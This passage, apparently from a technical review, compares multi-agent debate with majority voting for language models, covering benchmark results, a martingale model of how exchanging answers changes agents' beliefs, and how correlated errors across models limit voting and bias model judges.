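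Zhang and colleagues ran self-consistency on seven of the tests. They left out two others that asked for computer programs, because it is hard to sort programs automatically into matching answers. With GPT-4o mini, self-consistency had the highest score on five of the seven. On GSM8K it scored 95.7%, against 94.9% for Du and colleagues' debate. That debate led on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, by 75.4% to 74.0%, and ChatEval led on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, by 68.9% to 67.1%. Adding agents or rounds rarely changed the outcome, while self-consistency improved steadily with more tokens.

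The comparison puts debate at a disadvantage because the voters in self-consistency were told to think step by step, while two of the debate methods, Du and colleagues' and ChatEval, did not explicitly include that instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that adding it improved these debates, so part of the vote's advantage over them may come from the prompt. They also write that Du and colleagues' debate scored below the single step-by-step answer on all nine tests with GPT-4o mini, but their own table shows it ahead on GSM8K and MATH and tied on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

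Debates did better when each agent drew its replies at random from two different models. Zhang and colleagues compared these mixed debates with the average of the two models' single answers, but not with a vote among answers from the same two models, so the gain could come from the mixture or from the discussion.

To separate the effects of voting and discussion, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a vote on the agents' first answers with the result after a debate, using five agents and seven tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two small open models. In the debate, each agent read every other agent's answers and revised its own twice.

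| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, one agent | Debate | Vote | Llama 3.1-8B, one agent | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
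| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF (which reply people preferred) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

The vote had the higher average with both models, although it used five calls per question and the debate used fifteen. With Qwen, this debate was the best of the nine setups that Choi and colleagues tried. With Llama, a debate in which agents read only some of the others averaged 69.9%, which was slightly better but still below the vote. Longer debates did worse. With Qwen, the average fell from 73.8% after two revisions to 70.5% after five.

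The results behind these averages differ by task. With Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five tests, debate tied once and scored slightly higher four times, averaging 70.3% against the vote's 69.1%. With Llama, the vote also led on those five, by 66.1% to 64.7%. Voting was much better at calculation, and neither method had a consistent advantage elsewhere. The vote used a third as many calls, which is a reason to prefer it even where the two methods tie.

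Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which exchanging answers leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged. They also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, and again found that the vote accounted for most of the gain.

### Results in favor of debate

In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) found that debate was more accurate than a vote with the same number of calls. They tested it on 1,610 online shopping products in five categories. The model sees a product's picture and title and has to choose an attribute that the text does not state, such as the shape of a neckline. GPT-4o got 85.7% right with one answer and 86.7% with a vote among ten. Two agents debating for five rounds, which also takes ten calls, got 87.9%. The largest gain over the vote was for household goods, where debate got 85.8% and the vote got 83.2%.

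Part of this lead appears to come from choosing the best round after seeing the results. A second table in the same paper gives results after two, three, four and five rounds. In each category, the debate's score in the first table equals the best score that two agents reached in the second. That best score came in round two for footwear, jewelry and food, in round three for household goods and in round five for clothing. Someone using the system would not know in advance which round to stop at.

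In the second table, two agents that always debate for five rounds have an overall accuracy of 86.8%, only 0.1 points above the vote. (The average of their five category scores, weighted by the number of products, is 87.2%, so the overall figure may contain an error.) Their accuracy after two rounds was 87.4%. This is the paper's best evidence for debate, because two agents complete two rounds with four calls, while the vote used ten. However, the 0.7-point lead over the vote is about 12 products, which is smaller than the standard error of either score.

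Debate may have an advantage on such a task because an agent can point out a detail in the picture that another has overlooked, and the other can then check it. Huang and Caragea suggest a similar explanation, that agents combine clues from the picture and the text. With two rounds, accuracy fell from 87.4% for two agents to 86.2% for five. Huang and Caragea matched the number of calls but not the number of tokens, and they acknowledge that the growing transcript makes debate use more tokens than the vote.

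According to Pavlíček and colleagues' summary, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) also found debate more accurate than self-consistency, by 1.3 points, when both used the same amount of compute, as estimated from running time. The model answered multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge. The difference was within the study's stated uncertainty, so it shows that debate can be about as accurate as a vote when compute is strictly limited, but not that it is better.

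### Other ways to spend the budget

Another alternative to a debate, besides a vote, is to let a single agent reason for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same number of reasoning tokens. They tested them on multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts, such as identifying a film's director and then finding that person's birthplace. The single agents did at least as well as the multi-agent systems.

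Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose one agent reads a text and writes a message about it, and a second agent answers from the message alone. The message cannot contain more information about the correct answer than the text does, and it may contain less. A single agent that makes full use of the text and its own reasoning therefore has at least as much information as the second agent. The argument is strongest for systems that pass work from one agent to the next. In Du and colleagues' debate, every agent still has the question and receives the others' full replies, so less information can be lost.

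The argument also depends on the single agent using its whole context perfectly, which real models do not do. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that several agents can catch up when a single agent uses its context badly. Pavlíček and colleagues report that this happened only when the context was heavily corrupted, and that adding irrelevant sentences was not enough. Because the study compared several agents with one long chain of reasoning, it does not show how a vote would have done with the same tokens.

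Another option is to divide the work into roles. Pavlíček and colleagues built a "Tribunal" for checking claims. One role quotes the evidence and another looks for counter-evidence, and both can argue for or against the claim. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without seeing what its proposer wanted it to show, and a program derives the verdict. This differs from a debate in which agents revise their own answers, but the same question about compute applies.

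They tested the Tribunal on 300 real-world claims, using the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 in every role. Each procedure received the same passages and could not search for more. A single judge gave 186 correct verdicts and a vote among five readings gave 196. The Tribunal gave 164, although it used about 17,200 tokens per claim, almost as many as the vote's 18,700. Its main weakness was that it often failed to reach a decision. When it did decide, it was right 78% of the time, about the same as the vote's 77%. Its rules also made it almost impossible to return the verdict "conflicting evidence", which was correct for 45 claims.

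A combined system used the Tribunal's verdict where there was one and the single judge's verdict otherwise. It got 195 claims right, one fewer than the vote, and used slightly more tokens. Voting did not help in the earlier test with 100 claims, where a single reading gave 50 correct verdicts, a vote among eight gave 48 and an earlier version of the Tribunal gave 47. The model started from eight passages retrieved from archived web pages, and rereading them could not supply evidence they lacked.

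Using a larger model can work better than either debate or voting. Pavlíček and colleagues report that in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, no arrangement of calls to an 8-billion-parameter model matched one step-by-step answer from a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family. In their own fact-checking test, however, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 gave 156 correct verdicts, compared with 186 for the smaller version, mostly because the larger model more often answered that there was not enough information.

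Other rules can also combine independent answers better than a plain majority vote. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) divided 128 answers per question from a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, into 16 groups. Each group votes for its most frequent answer, but the more its answers differ, the more of its vote it passes to groups with similar reasoning. On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, this scored 42.2%, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote among the groups. A debate that narrowly beats a majority vote might therefore lose to a better rule for counting the same answers. However, the method needs many samples and a second model to measure how similar the reasoning is.

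### Tests of factual recall

Many of these comparisons provide little evidence about hallucinated facts. GSM8K, MATH and the arithmetic tests measure calculation, and the shopping test measures how well a model interprets a picture. Pavlíček and colleagues gave the models the evidence for the claims. Huang and colleagues' result, the clearest win for voting in a large test, comes from mathematics alone.

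MMLU and the medical exams come closest to testing recall, although some of their questions also require reasoning. Results on them are mixed. Debate beat the vote by 4 points in Du and colleagues' test of 100 MMLU questions. When Smit and colleagues compared methods at their best settings, Du and colleagues' debate beat self-consistency by 64% to 60% on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, but lost by 73% to 78% on the clinical part of MMLU. Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap with GPT-4o mini on MMLU, at 74.7% for the debate and 82.1% for the vote, but only the voters were told to think step by step. On professional medicine, Choi and colleagues found debate ahead by 1.1 points with Qwen and the vote ahead by 3.3 with Llama.

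All of these tests have a short list of possible answers. Only the biography task required agents to produce facts in their own words, and it didn't compare debate with a vote. A single biography is a weak baseline for three agents that write and revise six. A fairer baseline would have a model write six biographies independently and then merge them, keeping the facts that appear in most of them.

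## Why exchanging answers adds little on average, and when it adds more

Choi and colleagues explain their benchmark results with a theory in which agents affect one another only through the answers they give, so debate leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged. The theory ignores the arguments behind the answers, which suggests that debate might do better when those arguments influence the agents.

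### Beliefs as counts

The theory describes an agent's belief about a question as a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. If a question has one right and one wrong answer, an agent with the numbers (2, 1) is right with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 0.667. An agent with the numbers (20, 10) is right just as often, but its belief is firmer, because a few new answers change the proportions much less.

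The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution, such as 0.8 for the right answer and 0.2 for the wrong one, and then draws its answer using those probabilities. The first draw represents the agent's uncertainty about the question, and the second represents the random sampling of text. Overall, the probability of each answer is its share of the total count.

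After each round, an agent adds 1 to the count of an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself. Suppose its counts add up to S, its belief in the right answer is p, and it reads n answers. Then

new belief = (pS + number of right answers) / (S + n)

If the agents it reads also have an average belief of p, about np of their answers will be right. The expected new belief is (pS + np)/(S + n) = p, the same as before. A sequence like this is called a **martingale**, which means that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, since each bet changes the amount but the expected change is zero.

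A rational learner's belief in the truth normally rises on average as it gets evidence from the world. In a debate, however, the agents draw their answers from beliefs they already hold, so an agent that counts these answers as evidence learns nothing new about the question.

### Three agents and two answers

Suppose three agents start with the counts (2, 1) and all read one another's answers. Each is right with probability p = 0.667, so a majority vote before any debate is right with probability 3p² − 2p³ = 0.741. The table shows what can happen in one revision.

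| Right first answers | Probability | New counts of every agent | New belief | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | (5, 1) | 0.833 | 0.926 |
| 2 | 12/27 | (4, 2) | 0.667 | 0.741 |
| 1 | 6/27 | (3, 3) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 1/27 | (2, 4) | 0.333 | 0.259 |

Weighting each row by its probability gives a mean belief of 0.667, as before, but the vote is now right with probability 0.724 instead of 0.741. All three agents have read the same answers, so their beliefs shift in the same direction, and their new answers correct one another less well than independent answers would. A second revision lowers the vote's probability of being right to 0.718. If the agents had started with the firmer counts (20, 10), one revision would have lowered it only to 0.740.

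In this example, debate takes more compute than a vote and gives a slightly worse result. Longer debates also tended to score lower on the benchmark.

### Accuracy in real debates

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of five agents before any vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy hardly changed over five rounds on several tests. It stayed at 80.2% on professional medicine, and went from 79.0% to 78.7% on HellaSwag and from 82.3% to 83.4% on CommonsenseQA. But accuracy fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, which the theory does not predict.

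A flat line is also weak evidence for the theory, because agents that all agree after one exchange and then stop changing their answers would produce the same line. Choi and colleagues tested the theory more directly by running the next round of some formal-logic debates five times and comparing the average accuracy with the accuracy just before that round. The two differed by at most 2.3 percentage points. With three GPT-4 agents, one revision changed the accuracy of the vote by no more than one point on any of four tests.

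The first exchange may be an exception. Choi and colleagues call the independent answers round 0 and report accuracy from round 1, which suggests that round 1 follows the first exchange. If so, that exchange made agents much worse at arithmetic. Single Qwen agents got 81.4% of the arithmetic problems right, but the average in round 1 was 54.0%. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 73.2% and 63.4%. The limit of 512 tokens per reply could be part of the cause, because it might cut off an agent that discusses other solutions before giving its own.

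### When the assumptions fail

The theorem applies only when each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does when identical agents all read one another. Agents of different strength violate this condition, but that alone doesn't raise their average accuracy.

Suppose one agent is right with probability 0.9 and two others with probability 0.5, and each agent's counts add up to 3. After one exchange, the strong agent's expected belief falls to 0.767 and each weak agent's rises to 0.567, so the average stays at 0.633. Choi and colleagues prove that the average expected belief stays the same whenever the agents are fully connected and their counts have the same total.

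Even agents that merely count answers can gain on average from an exchange if the ones that are more often right also change their beliefs less. When the strong agent's counts add up to 30 instead of 3, its expected belief falls only to 0.876, and the average of the three agents rises to 0.670.

The other main assumption is that agents ignore the quality of arguments. In the theory, a careful proof and an unsupported guess each add 1 to a count. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend the theory by letting an agent add further counts after judging the arguments it has read, which they call its private critique. Suppose the agent adds m such counts and on average puts a share r of them on the right answer. Its expected belief then changes by

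m(r − p) / (S + m + n)

If each agent in the three-agent example adds three counts of its own and places 80% of them correctly, its expected belief rises by 3 × (0.8 − 0.667)/9 = 0.044, from 0.667 to 0.711. The belief rises on average only if r is greater than p, meaning that the agent is better at recognizing a right answer than at producing one. If the two are equal, the average stays the same. If wrong answers come with more convincing arguments, r can be smaller than p, and the debate then makes the agent less accurate. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) notes that this can happen in mathematics even when the other agents' solutions contain useful information.

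*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) similarly distinguishes a neutral regime, in which exchange adds nothing on average, from a corrective one, in which belief drifts toward the right answer. Its simplest condition for the corrective regime is that at least one agent starts with the right answer. This is not enough for agents that only count answers. In the table above, when only one of three answers is right, every agent's belief in the right answer falls from 0.667 to 0.5. For exchange to help in that case, something about the right answer must lead agents to give it more weight than the wrong ones.

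Even with a good critique, the gains shrink from round to round. An agent's counts keep growing, so each new judgment moves its belief less. The agents also become more alike, which makes the final vote less useful. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why accuracy often peaks after a few rounds and then declines.

They also tried to train models to critique better. They gave small Qwen models pairs of the models' own solutions to mathematics problems and rewarded them for reaching the correct answer after reading both. The comparison models received similar training on the problems alone. With five agents and one revision, the 8-billion-parameter comparison model averaged 53.6% after debate, slightly below the 54.2% from a vote on its first answers. With debate training, the model of that size averaged 61.6% after debate and 56.7% from the vote. Debate's lead over the vote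 also grew for the two smaller models, from 0.1 to 3.5 points and from 0.8 to 1.7 points.

This is evidence that models can learn to use one another's reasoning, at least in mathematics. It doesn't show that debate is the best use of model calls, because the debate used ten and the vote used only five. Liu and colleagues did not report a vote among ten answers, but a vote among 32 from the trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.1% on the three sets of competition problems, compared with 52.7% for the debate.

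### Checking a sum and checking a date

In mathematics, there is good reason to expect r to exceed p, because an agent can check a sum by redoing it. Checking a finished solution takes a single pass, whereas finding one may take several attempts.

An agent given a bare claim such as "she was born on 14 May" can only compare the date with its knowledge from training, which is the same for both agents when they are copies of one model.

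But recognizing a fact can be easier than recalling it, as in a multiple-choice exam. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied this difference by training open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. Models from four families learned to tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it themselves. When training continued on unrelated facts, they first lost the ability to produce the answer, and only later the ability to recognize it.

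Larger models show the same difference on real facts. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, it was right about half the time. When shown a score instead, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected altered ones 88% of the time. If two people propose different scores, one of them correct, and the model judges each separately, it would accept only the correct one in about 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest.

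An agent that cannot recall a fact may therefore recognize it when another agent proposes it. This could be why the agent that had answered Spain in Du and colleagues' birthplace example switched to Cuba. But Davidson and colleagues' results also show that this can help with only a narrow range of facts. Models could neither recall nor recognize facts with very little coverage, such as old lottery numbers, and they needed little help with well-covered facts because they could already do both. Facts that change over time are a further problem, because after training on an updated fact, the open models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the new and the old one when someone proposed them. Letting the frontier models reason for longer did not meaningfully improve recall or overall accuracy in checking.

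The altered scores may also have been easier to reject than the errors in a debate. In a debate, the false answer comes from another agent, often a copy of the same model, which produced it because it assigned it a high enough probability. Davidson and colleagues make the related point that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France much more easily than "London".

Recognition of this kind doesn't require a debate either, because the knowledge comes from the reading agent's own memory and the other agent's argument adds nothing to it. A program could collect several answers from one model and then ask the model about each in a new conversation. A debate that improves accuracy on bare facts should therefore have to beat this simpler check as well as a vote.

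### Steering a debate toward the vote

If ordinary exchange has no preferred direction, a program can try to give it one. Choi and colleagues tested three modified debates:

- Keep the majority answer: an agent that agreed with the majority in the last round repeats its answer instead of revising it.
- Follow the majority: with a probability of 30%, an agent adopts the majority's last answer. Otherwise it revises as usual.
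- Lock correct answers: once an agent gives the correct answer, it keeps it for the rest of the debate. This requires knowing the correct answer, so nobody could use it in practice.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five Qwen2.5-7B agents after five revisions. The average covers all seven tests in the benchmark, including three not shown.

| Procedure | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Professional medicine | Formal logic | Average of seven |
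|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 67.0 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 50.0 | 70.8 |
| Keep the majority answer | 89.0 | 91.3 | 80.9 | 50.8 | 75.2 |
| Follow the majority | 90.0 | 91.3 | 79.8 | 54.0 | 75.8 |
| Lock correct answers | 94.0 | 96.7 | 89.0 | 68.3 | 82.9 |
| Vote without debate | 99.0 | 94.0 | 79.4 | 54.0 | 76.9 |

(Another table in the same paper gives 70.5% for the ordinary debate, because its score for formal logic differs.)

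The two usable modifications recover most of the accuracy that ordinary debate loses, and both average 76.3% after two revisions. Neither reached the vote's 76.9% at any number of revisions. This makes sense because both use the vote as a substitute for the correct answer, which keeps the debate closer to a result that was available before it began.

Choi and colleagues treat the locked version as an upper bound on what a bias toward correct answers could achieve. This bound is generous because every revision gives an agent another chance to hit the right answer and keep it. On a question with two options, an agent that guessed at random six times would find the right one 98% of the time. The locked version scored below the vote on arithmetic, although Choi and colleagues write that it always beat the vote. This could hardly have happened if the program had locked the same first answers on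 which the vote did so well. Either locking began only after the first exchange or the runs started from different answers.

Choi and colleagues also found that debate can appear to help without correcting any mistakes. On GSM8K, when they asked agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and the debate 88.7%. When they instead extracted answers from the text using Du and colleagues' method, which missed many correct answers, especially in the independent replies, the vote scored 67.0% and the debate 75.3%. Agents that read one another's replies may settle on a format that the program can extract, which would raise their score even if their reasoning were no better.

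### Confidence and more varied first answers

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to improve both the answers that start a debate and the way agents use them. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B with five agents and five rounds, counting the first answers as a round.

To vary the first answers, the researchers collected ten and chose five that included as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one right first answer from 79.2% to 91.0% with Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% with Llama.

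The selection can also turn a correct majority into a minority. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, all three wrong answers enter the debate, leaving at most two right answers among the five that start it. Zhu and colleagues prove that varied answers help, but the proof assumes that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers. Their data support this only weakly. The correlation between variety and the gain from debate was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, so variety accounted for less than 1% of the differences in gain.

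Their other change was to have each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10. They trained the models to give high confidence when right and low when wrong, and to take the confidence of others into account. In the theory, a confident answer now adds more to the counts than a hesitant one. If confident answers are more often right, belief in the right answer is expected to rise instead of staying level, which makes it a submartingale.

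For the three agents with counts (2, 1), if every right answer adds 2 and every wrong answer still adds 1, one revision raises mean belief from 0.667 to 0.736 and the probability that the vote is right from 0.741 to 0.805. But a vote can also use confidence without any debate. If right first answers count double and ties are broken at random, the weighted vote is right with probability 0.852.

The table shows the main results as percentages of correct answers. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that Zhu and colleagues did not use in training.

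| Method | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, GPQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MMLU | Llama, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.8 | 76.4 | 33.5 | 87.0 | 71.1 | 29.0 |
| Ordinary debate | 84.7 | 72.7 | 33.9 | 85.0 | 68.0 | 31.6 |
| Varied first answers | 92.0 | 74.3 | 33.4 | 86.3 | 68.7 | 32.1 |
| Trained confidence | 91.0 | 76.9 | 35.0 | 88.2 | 72.0 | 35.2 |
| Both | 93.2 | 76.9 | 36.1 | 89.0 | 71.3 | 35.2 |

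On MMLU, the test here closest to factual recall, varied first answers alone did worse with both models than the vote did. Trained confidence beat the vote by 0.5 and 0.9 points on MMLU, and by 1.5 and 6.2 points on GPQA.

Training may explain much of this, because the voters were untrained models. Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to pick the best answer without rewarding accurate confidence. Starting from varied answers, these agents scored 35.3% and 35.0% on GPQA, close to the 36.1% and 35.2% scored by agents that had learned to use confidence. On MMLU, the confidence reward added 1.7 and 1.3 points. Zhu and colleagues did not report a vote among the trained agents or a vote weighted by their confidence, so it is unclear how much the exchange itself contributed.

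### Asking for missing evidence

The instructions given to agents can also determine whether good arguments reach the person or model that decides. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compare three kinds of debate between two different models. In a competitive debate, each agent defends an assigned position before a judge. In a consensus-seeking debate, which is Du and colleagues' design, agents revise their answers toward agreement. In the new collaborative debate, each agent must supply evidence the other missed, accept the other's correct points, state its confidence, and name possible weaknesses in its own claims. A program checks that the agents' quotations match the source exactly, and a judge model gives the verdict. The debate takes place only if the two models disagree at first.

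Chen and colleagues argue that competition rewards agents for winning even with empty or misleading messages, while seeking consensus removes useful disagreement. They prove that collaboration does at least as well as either, but they define collaborative agents as ones that try to give the judge information about the truth. Prompting agents to do this doesn't guarantee that they will, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

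The main task was to decide whether an answer written by GPT-4 contained an error. Some answers were mathematics problems that had to meet certain requirements, some were judgments about claims with evidence attached, and some were judgments about whether a question had an answer. Chen and colleagues scored the results with F2, which combines precision P (the share of flagged answers that really contain an error) with recall R (the share of errors found):

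F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula gives more weight to recall. Over ten runs, GPT-4o mini alone averaged 81.0% and Llama 3.1-70B alone averaged 77.3%. When the two debated with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the collaborative debate scored 83.5%, the consensus-seeking debate 82.1% and the competitive debate 62.1%. With Llama as the judge, the collaborative debate scored 83.1%. The two collaborative scores were 2.6 and 2.1 points higher than GPT-4o mini alone. But when GPT-4o mini worked with the much weaker Mistral Small, the collaborative debate scored 79.4%, lower than GPT-4o mini alone.

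The collaborative debate also beat repeated samples from either model when both methods used the same number of tokens. A vote that drew on both models leveled off at about 82%, even with 28 calls. The study is some of the better evidence that an exchange can improve on a vote. The task may be part of the reason, because the judge is given the text and can check whether an alleged error is there.

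The choice of F2 calls for some caution because a checker that flagged every answer would score 83.3% if half of the answers contained an error. In a separate single run, the collaborative debate scored 76.3% on F1, which weights precision and recall equally, compared with 74.9% for GPT-4o mini alone, a gain of 1.4 points.

On other tasks the results were less clear. With 16 calls per question on GSM8K, a collaborative debate between two small models scored 90.6%, about the same as the better model alone (90.8%). On 30 hard competition problems, the debate solved six, compared with four for the better model. In the error-detection task, Chen and colleagues found that how the consensus-seeking agents settled their disagreements depended little on which agent was right, as one would expect if agents respond to answers and not to reasons.

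### Overturning a wrong majority

Arguments are most likely to help on logic puzzles, because a reader can check every step. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Agents have to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role. If an agent proposes that Rachel is a knight and Violet is a knave, any other agent can point out that Rachel's statement would then be false, which is impossible for a knight.

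Three agents independently assigned a role to every character. They then discussed the characters one at a time and could revise each character's role after discussing it. In puzzles with four characters, the share of individual agents' solutions that were completely correct rose from 35.3% to 77.1%. With eight characters, it rose from 22.7% to 44.9%. For the group's solutions, which combined the majority's choice for each character, the share rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight.

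Gains this large are far from the constant average the theory predicts, but they may not come from the exchange alone. The agents wrote their first solutions in one go and later examined the puzzle character by character, which gave them much more time to reason. Wu and colleagues do not report how well a single agent would do if it followed the same steps without input from the others. A stronger model could also break ties in the group's final decision, although this cannot explain why the individual agents improved.

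Their analysis of individual discussions shows that agents rarely resisted a wrong majority. When the majority was right at first, agents ended with the right role more than 97% of the time. When it was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right role in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of the teams. Correcting a wrong majority had the strongest positive link with the final score, especially in larger puzzles. Some link is inevitable, because a group that keeps a wrong majority also keeps a wrong role in its solution.

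Across the experiments, the accuracy of the first answers was the best predictor of the final result. Going through the characters a second time made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the agents' confidence. Unlike the agents in Zhu and colleagues' study, these agents had not been trained to use one another's confidence. After controlling for the other factors, results were somewhat better on puzzles that started without a clear majority. An agent with the right role then faces less pressure to change its answer, and the others have more reason to check its argument.

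## Choosing which models to combine

In the puzzle debates described above, the accuracy of the first answers predicted the final result better than anything else, and that accuracy depends on which models are chosen. Adding a model helps only if it is right on some of the questions that the others get wrong. Three models that are each right 70% of the time gain nothing from a majority vote if they all miss the same questions, as in the extreme case of the jury theorem. If no two of them miss the same question, the vote is always right. The models' individual scores are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires comparing the models' answers question by question.

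### Measuring shared errors

Suppose two models answer 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Model A gets 50 wrong and model B gets 60 wrong. Both models get the same 35 questions wrong, and on 21 of those they choose the same wrong option.

**Agreement when both are wrong** is 21/35, or 60%. Two models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. High agreement is bad for voting because the wrong votes collect on one option instead of splitting across several.

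**Correlation of errors** shows whether the models tend to miss the same questions, whatever answers they give. If a and b are the two error rates and c is the share of questions that both models miss, the correlation is

ρ = (c − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Here a = 0.25, b = 0.30 and c = 0.175, which gives ρ = 0.100/0.198 = 0.50. A correlation of 0 means one model's mistakes are unrelated to the other's, and a correlation of 1 means they miss exactly the same questions.

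The **oracle ceiling** is 82.5%, because at least one model is right on 165 of the 200 questions. Model A alone is right on 75%, so even a perfect judge choosing between the two answers could add only 7.5 percentage points.

The share of questions on which two models agree, right or wrong, is less useful, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make unrelated errors are both right on 81% of questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

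CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so two models almost evenly split between the same two options count as similar even if they choose different ones.

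All of these measures except the observed agreement require known answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, describe a way to find some shared errors without them, by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and if both models do this, they share an error. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is a lower limit on how often both models accept a false claim. But the method misses every case in which the models accept the false claim and reject the true one. In tests of 15 open models, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes.

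### How similar the errors of current models are

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), which used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. Most of these had ten options, so chance agreement was only 13%, but when two models were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time.

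Models from the same developer agreed on their errors more often, by 6.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture, which was known only for the Hugging Face models, added another 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more often, even if they had different developers and architectures. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced any connection between the two.

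Goel and colleagues found the same trend with accuracy in a study of 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this.

Mistakes in the tests could explain part of both results. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong for giving the right one, and will appear to share an error. Kim and colleagues' questions come from MMLU, which contains enough of these mistakes that other researchers have published a corrected subset. A user can find out how much this matters by checking the questions that all the good models "fail".

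Shared errors also affect models that act as judges. Kim and colleagues tested the simplest kind of judge, which marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the model it grades on 60%. Suppose also that both miss 15%, including 9% on which they give the same wrong answer. The judge wrongly accepts that 9% and wrongly rejects the 5% that only the model gets right. The model scores 60 + 9 − 5 = 64%, 4 points above its true accuracy.

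When a judge grades a model more accurate than itself, it usually marks more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Consistent with this, judges on HELM underrated models stronger than themselves and overrated weaker ones, especially those from the same company as the judge.

Goel and colleagues had judge models decide whether free-text answers were correct without seeing the solution. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). A judge can therefore still favor a model from another company if the two make similar mistakes.

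### The effective number of votes

The formula used earlier for repeated messages in a debate, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), also gives a rough effective number of votes for n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ. Nine models with a correlation of 0.4 count as about 9/(1 + 8 × 0.4) = 2.1 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/0.4 = 2.5.

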